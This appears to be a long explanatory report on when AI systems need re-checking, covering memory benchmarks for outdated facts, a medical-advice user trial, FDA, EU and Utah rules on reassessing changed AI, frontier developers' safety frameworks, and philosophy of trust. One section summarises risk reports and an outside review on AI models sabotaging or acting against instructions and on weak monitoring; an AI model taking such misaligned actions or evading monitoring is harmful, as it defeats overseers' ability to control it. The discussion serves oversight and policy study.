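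MemoryAgentBench, a 2025 test, used statements that contradict earlier ones. *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (2026) collects its published scores. On the longest texts, GPT-5-mini gave the updated fact 78% of the time when asked for it directly, but only 28% of the time when it had to combine several facts. GPT-4o scored 60% and 5%. An assistant with this weakness might correctly state that the translator lives in Portugal and still give her the filing deadline for her old country.

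#### Changes that users don't announce

People seldom tell an assistant that a stored fact is out of date, so the assistant has to infer it from other things they mention. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) includes 400 scenarios of this kind, placed within long chat histories. In half of them, the new remark concerns the same fact as the old one, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a flat in Portland. In the other half, the new remark concerns a different fact that affects the old one, as when a user who cycles to work mentions a broken leg. The translator's move is the first kind of change, and the effect of her pregnancy on her medicines is the second.

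The best existing model they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 55.2% of the questions correctly, and GPT-5.4 handled 15.7%. CUPMem, a prototype that the researchers built on the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, scored 68.0%. The results depended heavily on how the user put the question:

| The question | Gemini 3.1 Pro, same fact | Gemini 3.1 Pro, knock-on effect | CUPMem, same fact | CUPMem, knock-on effect |
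|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old fact still holds | 92% | 69% | 91% | 89% |
| Takes the old fact for granted | 30% | 14% | 78% | 75% |
| Asks for advice and mentions neither fact | 71% | 55% | 32% | 43% |

If the translator asks how much of her usual painkiller she can take, she is assuming that the old fact still holds. Gemini did worst on such questions. Asking the assistant whether it remembers that she is pregnant would be a poor check, because a model can answer correctly and still give advice that ignores the pregnancy.

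The main difficulty seems to be deciding which fact applies. LightMem, the best of the existing memory programs in the study, retrieved the new information for 77.5% of the questions worded as if the old fact were still true, but still answered 99% of those wrong. CUPMem instead decides which old facts to retire as soon as a new one arrives. This helped a great deal with such questions, but CUPMem did worse than Gemini on ordinary requests for advice.

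The models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better. Some scenarios are also debatable. In one, a user who lives in Portland later finds a desert scorpion in a boot, and the assistant is expected to conclude that the user has moved. But the user might be on holiday, and a sensible assistant would ask.

*When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, on personal memories that conflicted in ways the record couldn't settle. The models detected the conflict more reliably than they handled it, and their replies often described it without including the question whose answer would have changed their advice.

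#### Why outdated facts come back

Memory programs typically look for stored sentences that resemble the question, and an old fact resembles it as much as a new one does. Murshed (2026) measured this in *StaleBench* with 892 public facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. Plain similarity search put an outdated version first 53% of the time. Choosing the newer of the two closest matches put the current version first 92.5% of the time.

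But the old version was usually still among the results passed to the model that wrote the answer. Murshed compared two systems that always ranked the same sentence first, only one of which had deleted outdated versions. When the sentences had no dates, the deletions improved accuracy by 29.5 points with one model and 65.6 with another. To delete an outdated version, though, the program must recognize that two sentences are about the same fact, which can be difficult. A method that relied on exact matches of full names ranked the current version first 97% of the time when every sentence gave the full name, but only 17% of the time when later sentences used short forms.

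Some facts also expire without the user saying anything to update them, and *Some Memories Must Fade* (2026) treats this as a separate thing to test. The translator's pregnancy will be over in about four months, whether or not she tells the assistant. If the assistant's memory still lists her as pregnant next year, it may steer her away from medicines she could safely take.

She can avoid much of this by correcting the stored facts, if the app lets her. If she knows which facts are relevant, she can also include them in the question: "I'm 24 weeks pregnant and live in Portugal. Can I take ibuprofen for back pain?"

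### A good model in a user's hands

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) reports a trial, led from the University of Oxford, of whether language models help people make medical decisions. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. The 1,298 British participants imagined themselves as the patient, named the conditions they might have and chose among five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

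| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People using the models were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

Much of the models' knowledge was missing from the users' answers. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of the conversations, well below 94.9%, and many users then left it out of their final answer. The models also mentioned about two wrong conditions for every right one, and users were not much better than chance at picking out the right ones.

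Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message left out important information, and the user added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and one was told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The usual ways of testing a model would not have predicted these results. The models' scores on exam questions about the same topics were largely unrelated to how well people did using the models. When another language model played the patient, its results were better than those of real people and only weakly related to them.

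All three models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also acting out a scenario, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully or take more care over the answer. But the trial is strong evidence that a model's good score doesn't mean the people using it will do as well.

The translator's own record is better evidence than an exam score, because the 48 right answers were to questions she had worded herself. But she was asking about a tax system she had dealt with for years and about her own ordinary ailments, so she knew what to mention. In Portugal she may not know that the date she became resident matters, and during her first pregnancy she may not think to say how many weeks pregnant she is. The assistant was reliable for her partly because she knew how to ask, and she hasn't yet learned to do that on these subjects.

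This affects how she should run her ten-question test. If she copies fully detailed questions from a pharmacist's leaflet, she will test how good the model is, and the result may be too favorable. She should type the questions as she normally would, before reading the leaflet, and then score what she would have done after reading each answer.

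## Rules on when a changed AI system must be assessed again

The translator can decide for herself when to test her assistant again. A regulator that approves an AI system has to decide in advance which changes require a new assessment, or the company that changes the system will decide alone whether the old approval still applies. Companies would put off useful repairs if every change cancelled the approval, but if no change did, a company could get one system approved and sell a different one under the same name.

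Four sets of rules differ on when a changed AI system must be assessed again. Under US medical device law and the EU's AI Act, this depends mainly on what the company has changed. In Utah's trials of AI prescribing, it depends mainly on what has gone wrong. The companies that build the most capable models base the decision on how much more a new model can do.

### Changes the FDA approves in advance

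The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorize many medical devices, including software, before companies can sell them. If a company later makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it normally has to apply again. This rule suits devices that rarely change, such as hip implants, better than AI models that their makers want to retrain every few months.

In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the main US law on food, drugs and devices. The section lets the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) describes the plan as a playbook for future updates. The company can make the listed updates without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan's steps for data, training, testing, labelling, security and release.

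The FDA finalized its guidance on these plans on 3 December 2024, and RAPS (2024), a society for regulatory specialists, noted a new section on keeping track of versions. Otherwise the FDA had changed little since its draft, according to Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*. The current text is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan has three parts, which Vecchione summarizes in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*:

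1. A description of the changes the company intends to make.
2. The methods it will use to develop, test and release them.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

In February 2020, the FDA authorized both Caption Guidance, software that guides people without specialist training through a heart ultrasound, and its maker's plan for later changes. The law did not yet mention such plans.

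Suppose a company makes software that finds fractures on X-rays and plans to retrain it on more images from the same types of scanner. The plan requires each new version to find at least 90% of the fractures in a set of test images, and at least 88% of those in patients over 75. A new version finds 94% overall but only 84% in the older patients. The company cannot release it under the plan, although it is better on average. If the plan had set only the overall minimum, the company could have released this version, and doctors who relied on it for elderly patients would have had the same trouble as the doctor with the readmission system.

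A company needs a new submission if a change is not in the plan, or if the company cannot follow the plan's methods or meet its pass marks. The FDA also expects planned changes to keep a device within its intended use, so the fracture software could not become a cancer detector through a planned change. The device must also be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a company cannot sell a weak product on the promise of improving it.

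Many companies get a device authorized by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Section 515C also restricts this comparison to the version of the older device that the FDA authorized, before any changes made under a plan. Otherwise, a version with a series of updates that no official had examined could become the standard for competitors.

### When the patients change and the device does not

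A plan for updates is little help when a model gets worse without one, as hospital models often do. Al-Horani and Tadesse (2026), in *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems*, argue that change control plans deal with planned, limited changes but struggle with unpredictable drift. They propose that hospitals act when a measurement crosses a threshold:

| What the hospital measures | Threshold | Response |
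|---|---|---|
| How far patients' data have moved from a reference set (the *population stability index*) | Above 0.1 | Investigate |
| The same | Above 0.2 | Retrain |
| AUC | Falls by more than 5% | Review |
| Calibration slope | Off by more than 20% | Review |
| Average squared gap between predictions and outcomes (the *Brier score*) | Rises by more than 15% | Review |
| Time since the last retraining | 6 to 12 months, with at least 5,000 patient encounters | Retrain |

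Under these thresholds, three of the four hospital systems that Kopanitsa followed would have needed a review after the first six months. The intensive-care and sepsis systems had calibration slopes about 30% below their starting values, and the AUC of the scan system had fallen by 8%. But the thresholds would have caught the decline in the intensive-care and sepsis systems late. Their slopes were already down by 13% during the first six months, when neither system would have crossed the threshold for slope or AUC.

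The rule for retraining is harder to defend because the stability index can rise while a model is still accurate, and retraining it automatically could then make it worse. However, Al-Horani and Tadesse include a human review of the cause before the hospital decides whether to recalibrate the model, go back to an earlier version or carry on. They also say hospitals should adjust the thresholds to their own patients and tolerance for risk.

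None of this is an FDA requirement. In September 2025 the agency requested public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, including how to detect drift and what should trigger a closer review. The request created no new duties.

### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's 2024 AI Act requires the provider of a *high-risk* system to complete a *conformity assessment* before selling it. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices. The assessment checks the system against requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight.

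A *substantial modification* triggers a new assessment. Article 3 of the Act defines it as a change made after the system goes on sale that meets two conditions:

1. The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the first assessment.
2. The change affects the system's compliance with the requirements, or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

Under the Act, changes to a system that keeps learning after it goes on sale do not count as substantial modifications if the provider settled them in advance and described them in the technical documents for the first assessment. This is close to the American approach, except that the FDA always reviews a change control plan, while an EU provider may have no outside reviewer. Providers assess their own systems for most of the uses that the Act lists separately, such as hiring and credit scoring, but an outside body must assess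 medical devices that count as high-risk.

The second condition leaves a lot to judgment. Suppose the developer of the readmission system sells it in the EU and releases the update that raises accuracy from 95% to 98% but moves all the errors to elderly patients. The purpose is the same, and the developer could argue that a more accurate system still complies. But the Act requires the instructions to give performance for specific groups of people, where appropriate. If the instructions gave a figure for elderly patients, the update has made it false, and the developer's argument is much weaker. If they gave only an overall figure, the update could pass without a new assessment.

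Changes made by a customer can also trigger the rule. A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties for it, so a hospital that retrains a model on its own patients' data needs to know whether the provider had planned for the retraining.

The EU relies on monitoring to deal with changes in the conditions in which a system is used. Providers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, and correct or withdraw it if it no longer complies. They are therefore responsible if a system becomes less accurate because its patients have changed, but this is not a modification and does not by itself require a new conformity assessment. Systems certified by an outside body are also checked periodically, because certificates expire after at most four or five years, depending on the type of system.

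These duties do not apply yet. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the separately listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety assessments, such as medical devices.

Most systems already on sale when the duties begin will be exempt until someone significantly changes their design. This spares companies from reassessing everything at once, but it also gives them a reason to leave old models unchanged. Retraining a model whose performance is declining, for example, may make the system subject to the whole Act.

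### Utah's count of patients

A state office in Utah can temporarily relax a rule for one AI product to gather evidence on whether the rule should change. In one of these pilots, the company Nolla Health lets an AI system issue initial prescriptions for acne, as Bruce reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026).

The system uses photographs of the patient's face and structured medical information to choose from a set of approved treatments for the skin. It cannot prescribe pills or treat severe acne, and it turns away or refers anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of review, which resemble those in two other Utah pilots where AI systems renew existing prescriptions:

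| Company | Doctors approve each prescription first | Doctors review each one afterwards | Doctors review a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla (acne) | First 100 patients | Up to 500 patients, daily | Weekly |
| Doctronic (common medicines) | First 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines | Next 1,000 patients | 5% to 10% a month |
| Legion (psychiatric medicines) | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly |

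The Doctronic figures come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) and a later change to it. The office also set pass marks for Legion. The system passes only if doctors agree with it on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

The state's general description of pilots like Nolla's sets out stricter rules than the news reports do. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two independent doctors approve each prescription in the first stage. A company can apply to move to the second stage only after at least 95% agreement over hundreds of cases, with no missed *hard stops* (cases that the system must refuse or refer). The second stage involves weekly reviews, and the third involves a monthly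 audit of at least 10% of prescriptions.

#### Whether an update resets the count

According to the state's published answers, after a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach, the company must tell the state within 24 hours, stop issuing prescriptions automatically and return to the first stage of the pilot, in which doctors review every prescription. The answers don't list a new version of the model as a reason to return to that stage.

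An update could still need permission. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla relaxes the rules only for the service described in the company's proposal, and all parties must sign any amendment. A version that departed from the proposal would therefore need a signed amendment. But Nolla could retrain a model without changing anything the proposal describes, and even a signed amendment would restart the count only if the parties agreed to that.

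In its proposal, Doctronic promises to update the system's clinical guidelines and safety settings regularly and to use patients' outcomes in training. The review schedule is based on the number of patients and has no provision for restarting after an update. By the 1,251st patient, the system may therefore differ considerably from the one that doctors checked on the first 250.

The sampling stage might catch a bad update, but slowly. Suppose, with invented volumes, that Nolla's system issues 300 prescriptions a month and doctors review 30 of them. The company says that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations. If an update cut this to 90%, doctors would disagree with about 30 prescriptions a month if they reviewed all 300, but their sample would include only about three of those. They would have a 41% chance of finding two or fewer, which would look normal because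 a system with 96% agreement produces that result in most months.

Restarting the count after every update would catch the problem sooner. Doctors would check the next 100 prescriptions before patients received them and would disagree with about ten instead of four. But a company that updated its model monthly would need doctors to approve a third of its prescriptions indefinitely, so it might stop making small improvements.

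The first two stages leave the company with several hundred cases that doctors have already judged, so it could check each new version with less work by running it on 500 of them before release. A version with 96% agreement would differ from the doctors on about 20 cases, and one with 90% agreement on about 50. The check would put no patient at risk, and doctors would need to look only at the cases where the new version had changed its answer. The company would have to keep the test cases out of the training data, or the new version could score well by having learned the answers.

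Utah has already accepted similar reasoning about medicines. Doctronic's system could originally move to the second stage after 250 prescriptions in total, an average of 1.3 for each of the 192 medicines on its original list. Now each group of medicines needs its own 250, and the state must still approve the move. If good results with blood pressure tablets are not enough evidence for antidepressants, good results from one version of the system may not be enough for the next.

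Nolla's pilot runs until 5 October 2027. Utah can extend an agreement by 12 months, at most twice, and can end it at any time. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the system is a medical device that also needed FDA review. If it is, federal rules on changes would apply to its updates, whatever Utah's agreement allows.

### Frontier models

Developers of the most capable AI models, often called *frontier models*, test them for dangers such as helping someone build a biological weapon or acting against human instructions. Their published safety frameworks set out when they will repeat these tests. The frameworks cover catastrophic risks, so a model that passes may still give the translator bad tax advice.

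Early frameworks set numerical thresholds for reassessment. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a new full assessment when a model had four times the *effective compute* of the last one assessed, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in training methods. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both used a time interval as well as a compute threshold, so a developer could not avoid testing by improving a model in many small steps.

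OpenAI's April 2025 framework relied more on judgment. It covered every new frontier model the company planned to release and unexpectedly capable updates to older models. It also covered changes in how people could use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if the changes meant that earlier findings no longer reasonably applied. Under this rule, a safety finding can go out of date even if the model's weights stay the same.

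Anthropic's 2026 policy calls for a risk report every three to six months, and such reports specify which models they cover. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions to be very low for the models in use in summer 2025. METR, an external research group that evaluates AI models, checked their work. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that the finding was also meant to cover future models within a stated scope.

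In Anthropic's February 2026 report, the argument about AI automating research and development was limited by capability. It applied to Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model, as METR (2026) notes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assesses AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, is limited by date and covers 16 February to 16 March.

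A limit on capability is rather like a change control plan because it specifies in advance which later models the finding covers. But it can be hard to decide which models are less capable. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described an internal model that was better than its Mythos 5 in some areas and worse in others, so a finding that covered "Mythos 5 or a less capable model" would be hard to apply to it. It would be more useful to compare the two on the skills that matter for the particular danger than to compare them overall.

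#### METR's review of October 2026

That August report raised Anthropic's rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR reviewed this part of the report in October. Its best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

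How long the low rating lasts depends on the reason for it. If a model is safe because training gave it good aims, or because monitoring would catch any attempt to cause harm, a more capable successor might be safe for the same reason. If it is safe because it can't cause a catastrophe, each gain in capability weakens the argument. This kind of safety finding therefore becomes outdated as the model improves, unlike a hospital's approval of a sepsis model, which becomes outdated when the model's performance declines.

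Repeating the same assessment may not be enough. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A developer whose next model is more capable therefore needs better tests and safeguards as well as an updated report.

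Outside review also takes time. Anthropic's report covered the period up to 15 July, before the release of Claude Opus 5, and METR published its review on 20 October. The review was still useful because it identified weaknesses in methods that Anthropic is likely to use again. But someone deciding in late October whether to worry about the newest model could not get the answer directly from the review.

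Illinois law SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. A yearly audit prevents a company from putting off outside scrutiny indefinitely, but auditors who come once a year cannot examine every model before release. For example, Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 between February and April 2026. An auditor could still check whether the company had followed its own triggers for reassessment with each model, which would make those triggers harder to ignore.

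### The same event under different rules

The four approaches can treat the same event quite differently:

| Event | FDA, with an approved plan | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Utah's pilots | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company retrains the model as planned | No new submission | No new assessment | No stated restart of the count | New tests if the model is much more capable |
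| It offers the system for a new purpose | New submission | New assessment | Signed amendment | New tests if the old findings no longer fit |
| The world changes but the model does not | No new submission | Monitoring, and correction if needed | Doctors' reviews may reveal a problem | Possibly covered in the next regular report |
| A year passes | Nothing further | Nothing, unless a certificate expires | The permission ends unless the state extends it | New risk reports, and audits in Illinois from 2028 |

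Utah's pilots have the weakest rule on updates, but their practice of having doctors review a random sample of prescriptions would be useful under the other regimes. The doctors may notice a decline caused by a new model, a fault in the surrounding software or a change in the patients, even if no one has identified the cause or decided whether it counts as a modification.

### Slower repairs

Companies object that reassessment delays repairs. Suppose a hospital system makes five avoidable errors a week and its maker has a fix ready. The FDA aims to decide on the most common type of device application within 90 days, counting only its own review time. The system would make about 64 more errors during a 90-day wait, but only five if a plan already covered the fix and testing took a week.

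This argues more strongly against treating every change alike than against testing. In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers removed a workaround because they thought doing so would improve their servers, but the workaround had been hiding a compiler error. A company that skips tests to save a week may leave its customers with a new error for much longer.

The delay also depends on the kind of repair. Going back to an earlier approved version should need little new evidence, provided that version still suits the current patients, and switching a system off should need none. A regulator could let companies do either immediately and explain afterwards. Retraining is riskier because nobody knows exactly what else it will change, so the tests should come first.

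### Plans too vague to bind

A company might instead write a plan so broad that it permits almost anything. Doctronic's promise of "regular updates to clinical guidelines and safety parameters" would be a poor change control plan, because it doesn't specify which updates are allowed or what result would stop one. The FDA is stricter. An authorized plan becomes part of the device's description, as Ballard Spahr explains, and the company must carry out updates exactly as specified.

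Exact numerical thresholds are easier to enforce, but they can miss important changes. A developer that tests again only when effective compute has quadrupled could overlook a dangerous skill that a model gained from better tools or a small amount of fine-tuning. A broader trigger, such as OpenAI's question of whether the old findings still reasonably apply, would cover that case, but it leaves the decision to a company that may want to release the model quickly. Using both is better, because the threshold would still require a test that the company might prefer to skip.

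Even a precise plan can allow a gradual decline if it compares each version only with the previous one. Suppose a plan accepts a new version that is at most two percentage points less accurate than the one it replaces, to allow for chance. Five updates that each lose 1.5 points would all pass, leaving the system 7.5 points less accurate than the version the regulator approved. If the plan compared every version with the approved one instead, the second update would fail because the total loss would have reached three points.

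## Whether one may stop checking what one trusts

Regulators can set out in advance which changes call for a new assessment, but most people who use an AI system have no such rule. They check its answers for a while, then stop wondering whether it is reliable. Philosophers disagree about whether that is a lapse or part of trusting something. Most of their arguments use examples such as ropes, stoves and restaurant bills, some of which resemble AI systems more than others.

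### The climbing rope

According to Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, to trust something fully is to have an attitude of not questioning that it will do its job. This attitude combines a tendency to accept that the thing will work with a tendency to brush off doubts about it. An experienced climber who hardly thinks about the rope fully trusts it in this sense, while a beginner who worries about it all the way up does not, though both depend on it equally. Someone can have this attitude with or without good evidence that the thing will work.

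Climbers can train themselves to trust a rope without questioning it. They climb a little above their last anchor and jump off repeatedly until falling bores them. They may have known from the start that modern ropes don't break in normal use, but now they can give their whole attention to the climb.

Nguyen thinks people with limited attention need this attitude. Someone who has chosen a restaurant for dinner doesn't reconsider every time her appetite shifts, though she would if the restaurant caught fire. It also takes fairly strong reasons to end trust. A person who trusts a friend's knowledge of films doesn't stop because the friend was wrong about one film.

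The same resistance leaves people exposed when something they trust gets worse, because the early signs are usually weak. Nguyen accepts this, and points out that Google Search might change without its users knowing. Climbers deciding whether to keep trusting an old rope can at least count its falls. An AI model doesn't wear out like a rope, but its provider can replace it with another that looks the same.

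One of Nguyen's examples suggests a way to limit the danger. A psychologist who studies the failings of memory may doubt her own memory in general, but she still trusts it, since she never questions what she remembers about breakfast or the time of her doctor's appointment. The translator could likewise test her tax assistant every few months and follow its answers between tests without checking them.

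### The stove

*Checking Again* (Friedman, 2019) describes someone who turns off the stove after breakfast and, before leaving the house, looks at the dial and sees that it is off. She looks again, then feels the burner, then has a neighbour check, then a friend. This wastes time, but each new check adds evidence, so Friedman asks whether anything would be wrong with it if the person had time to spare.

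The argument that something would be wrong runs as follows:

1. To check something is to inquire into it, and anyone who is inquiring into a question is suspending judgment about it.
2. A person who keeps rechecking therefore goes back and forth between believing that the stove is off and having no settled view.
3. Sometimes the evidence is too good for suspending judgment to be reasonable. Someone who has just been chatting with Joe at a party can't sensibly be agnostic about whether Joe is there.
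4. Good checks keep improving the evidence, so the person eventually reaches that point. To check again after that, she has to suspend judgment without justification.

Friedman doesn't object to an ordinary double-check of an address or a recipe, even by someone who knows the answer. Friedman doesn't specify how many checks are too many, and the number may depend on the stakes. Under this argument, people may still accept evidence they didn't seek, such as when the building's superintendent happens to call and mentions that the stove is off.

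Woodard, in *Why Double-Check?*, rejects the first step. Suppose two students know many of the answers on a mathematics exam. One has prepared well, finishes early and checks her work, while the other runs out of time. If checking meant suspending judgment, the student who checks would temporarily lose knowledge that the other keeps. Woodard finds this implausible. She thinks checking requires only some openness to being wrong or to learning more, which people can have about things they know.

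Both sides appeal to how people talk. Saying that you know you bought the tickets but wonder whether you did sounds confused, which supports Friedman. But you can naturally say that you know you bought them and are double-checking to be sure, which supports Woodard.

Woodard lists several things a person can gain by checking what she already knows, including certainty, a belief less likely to be overturned by new evidence, and protection against different kinds of error. Biologists who had seen dense bodies in blood platelets through a light microscope looked for them again with an electron microscope, which works by a different physical process. This is a good model for checking an AI system, because if the translator asks the same assistant the same question twice, it may well repeat a mistake, whereas an accountant would probably make different mistakes from the assistant's.

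Woodard also excludes checks that people make only for show. Someone who is certain she bought the tickets and looks up the receipt only to calm an anxious friend isn't really inquiring. The same goes for a company that reruns a safety test for its auditors and would release the model whatever the result.

Woodard seems right about the first step. A hospital can be confident in its sepsis model and still test it every year without pretending to have no opinion. But she and Friedman agree that repeated checking eventually becomes irrational, and a footnote in Friedman's paper matters more for AI than their disagreement. Friedman notes there that each check is, strictly speaking, about whether the stove is off *now*, which is a slightly different question each time. Friedman reasonably sets this aside because a stove that was off a minute ago is almost certainly still off.

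An AI provider can replace a model overnight, so a user can't set aside the question of whether the assistant is reliable. A test in January settles whether it was reliable then, but by June the question is partly open again, even by Friedman's standard. Her argument counts against repeatedly testing the same version on the same kind of question, but not against checking because something may have changed.

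### The restaurant bill

In an example from Palmira's *Higher-Order Evidence and the Duty to Double-Check*, Andrea adds up the prices of her dinner in her head and concludes that she owes $45. Someone trustworthy then tells her that she has taken a pill that very probably impairs her arithmetic without her noticing. The pill has actually had no effect. Andrea's evidence about the prices is as good as before, but the warning gives her reason to doubt her calculation. Philosophers call such a warning *higher-order evidence*.

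Many philosophers think the warning makes it irrational for Andrea to go on believing that she owes $45. Palmira reaches a similar conclusion on different grounds, arguing that Andrea ought to double-check and that, while she ought to, she may not treat the question as settled. This is because when a trustworthy person gives such a warning, the pill normally does work, and a check would reveal the mistake.

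News of an update affects the translator in much the same way. Her assistant's good answers from last year are still good, but she now has reason to doubt what they show about the assistant she uses today.

Andrea can check directly, by using a calculator or asking the restaurant's manager. She can also check indirectly, by taking a test for the pill's effects or finding out whether the person who warned her knows anything about pills. The translator can check directly by taking her question to an accountant. She can check indirectly by finding out what the update did, for example by giving the new version some old questions whose answers she knows. She usually learns more for the same effort from the indirect check, because the result also bears on all her later questions.

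The warning also doesn't always require another check. If Andrea had already used a calculator and asked the manager, she would have no duty to check again after a warning about her mental arithmetic. If the translator's accountant confirmed an answer in the spring, a summer update to the assistant is no reason to doubt it, as long as the tax rules haven't changed.

The comparison is imperfect because the pill very probably does harm, while many updates are improvements. Palmira's duty arises only when the warning is strong enough. A notice that the provider has replaced the model might be strong enough, at least for questions where a mistake would be serious, but a notice that the app has a new colour scheme would not.

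#### When updates are frequent

One objection is that if warnings are everywhere, people will constantly fail in their duty to double-check. Palmira replies that many checks take only a moment, that changing one's beliefs can be just as much work, and that a duty can exist even if most people fail to fulfil it. Practical needs can also outweigh the duty. If Andrea is late to collect a friend from the airport, she should leave without double-checking. These replies may successfully defend the principle, but they do little to help someone decide what to do about an assistant that changes every month.

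In another, more useful case of Palmira's, fifty trustworthy people tell Andrea about the pill, one after another. She checks each time and keeps getting $45. Her successes become evidence that she is reliable about the bill, and eventually another warning is too weak to require her to check again.

With AI updates, the duty should fade more slowly. Andrea's fifty warnings all concern the same pill, but fifty updates are more like fifty different pills. A good test result after the 49th update doesn't show that the 50th is harmless, though it does say something about how careful the provider is. A simple formula, known as Laplace's rule of succession, gives a rough idea of how much:

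chance that the next update does harm = 1 / (number of harmless updates so far + 2)

After ten harmless updates, the chance that the next one does harm is about 8%, and after fifty it is about 2%. These estimates assume that the user started with no idea how often updates do harm, that the updates are all alike, and that her checks would have caught any harm. If a change of model generation follows fifty small adjustments, the updates are no longer alike, so she should test again.

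#### When updates are silent

Palmira's principle can still require users to check after a silent update. Otherwise, providers could relieve their users of that duty by keeping quiet, which can't be right. Anyone who knows that providers make unannounced changes already has a weak warning, and it gets stronger the longer she goes without checking.

Chauvin and colleagues report about one suspected change per endpoint every 14 months. If changes came at random at that rate, the chance of at least one since the last check would be 7% after a month, 35% after six months and 58% after a year. Most changes probably wouldn't matter to a given user, and the rate will differ between providers. But these figures are a much better reason to check the assistant occasionally than to check every answer.

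### Must the user be able to tell?

On Raz's account, following an adviser is justified if it serves a person's own reasons better than deciding alone would. Raz later added that an authority must be *knowable* to the people under it. In *The Service Conception*, Kirby (2017) argues that this would require a person to believe that the authority meets Raz's conditions. An inquiry suited to the importance of the matter must also be able to confirm that belief, but the person doesn't need to have carried it out.

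On this reading, an authority is a tool that people choose to use. The translator uses her own judgment when she decides that the assistant knows better, so she remains self-reliant while she follows it. Someone who obeys out of fear may act correctly just as often, but she doesn't obey because she has judged that the authority knows better.

Kirby finds that other parts of Raz's work suggest the opposite. Raz defends governments that promote a good life for their citizens, including citizens with mistaken ideas of what that is. Kirby argues that this defence works only if people don't need to believe that the authority is legitimate, so Raz has to give up either the defence or the requirement that people hold this belief.

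The choice matters when updates are silent. If it is enough that the assistant is better, the translator is justified in following it until the day it gets worse than she is, whether or not she could have known which of them was better. If its superiority must be knowable, she isn't justified when she has no reasonable way to find out, even if the assistant is better than ever. The second view is more useful to her, since she can act only on what she can find out. It also implies that providers weaken their customers' grounds for relying on an assistant when they hide version numbers or withdraw an old model before anyone can compare it with the new one.

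Placani doubts that people can generally meet the requirement, for three reasons:

- Evidence that following an authority works better gives someone a reason to act *as if* it were legitimate, which falls short of believing that it is.
- People may be unable to compare the value of getting things right with the value of deciding for themselves.
- It may be too vague what counts as acting on better reasons.

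The gap between acting and believing needn't trouble the translator, since she only wants to act as if her app's judgment is better than hers. The comparison of values would trouble her only if she also wanted to understand her own finances. But vagueness is a difficulty for her. Suppose that after an update the app finds more deductions but makes slightly more mistakes. She could score it on ten test questions, but she would still have to decide whether fewer mistakes or a lower tax bill mattered more.

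### What replacing one's own reasons costs

Raz also holds that an authority's directive replaces a person's own reasons. Quigley (2023), in *Against Deference to Authority*, argues that this conflicts with the demand that authority be knowable. Suppose a government sensibly bans travel between districts during a pandemic. A woman has a sick relative who can't get proper care and lives a few streets away, across the district boundary. She is no expert on pandemics, but she knows something about this case that the lawmakers could not have known. To work out whether the ban has authority over her here, she must weigh the reasons for and against obeying it, even though the ban was supposed to spare her from weighing them.

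The translator has the same problem whenever she knows something the assistant doesn't, such as that she has just hired someone. The problem also arises over time, because once she stops working out her own answers, she no longer sees the disagreements that could reveal a decline.

Quigley notes that Raz forbids only *acting* on the excluded reasons. People may still think about them, though this seems to have little practical point unless they are watching for a change. The translator could sometimes work out her own answer first, follow the assistant anyway, and count how often they disagree.

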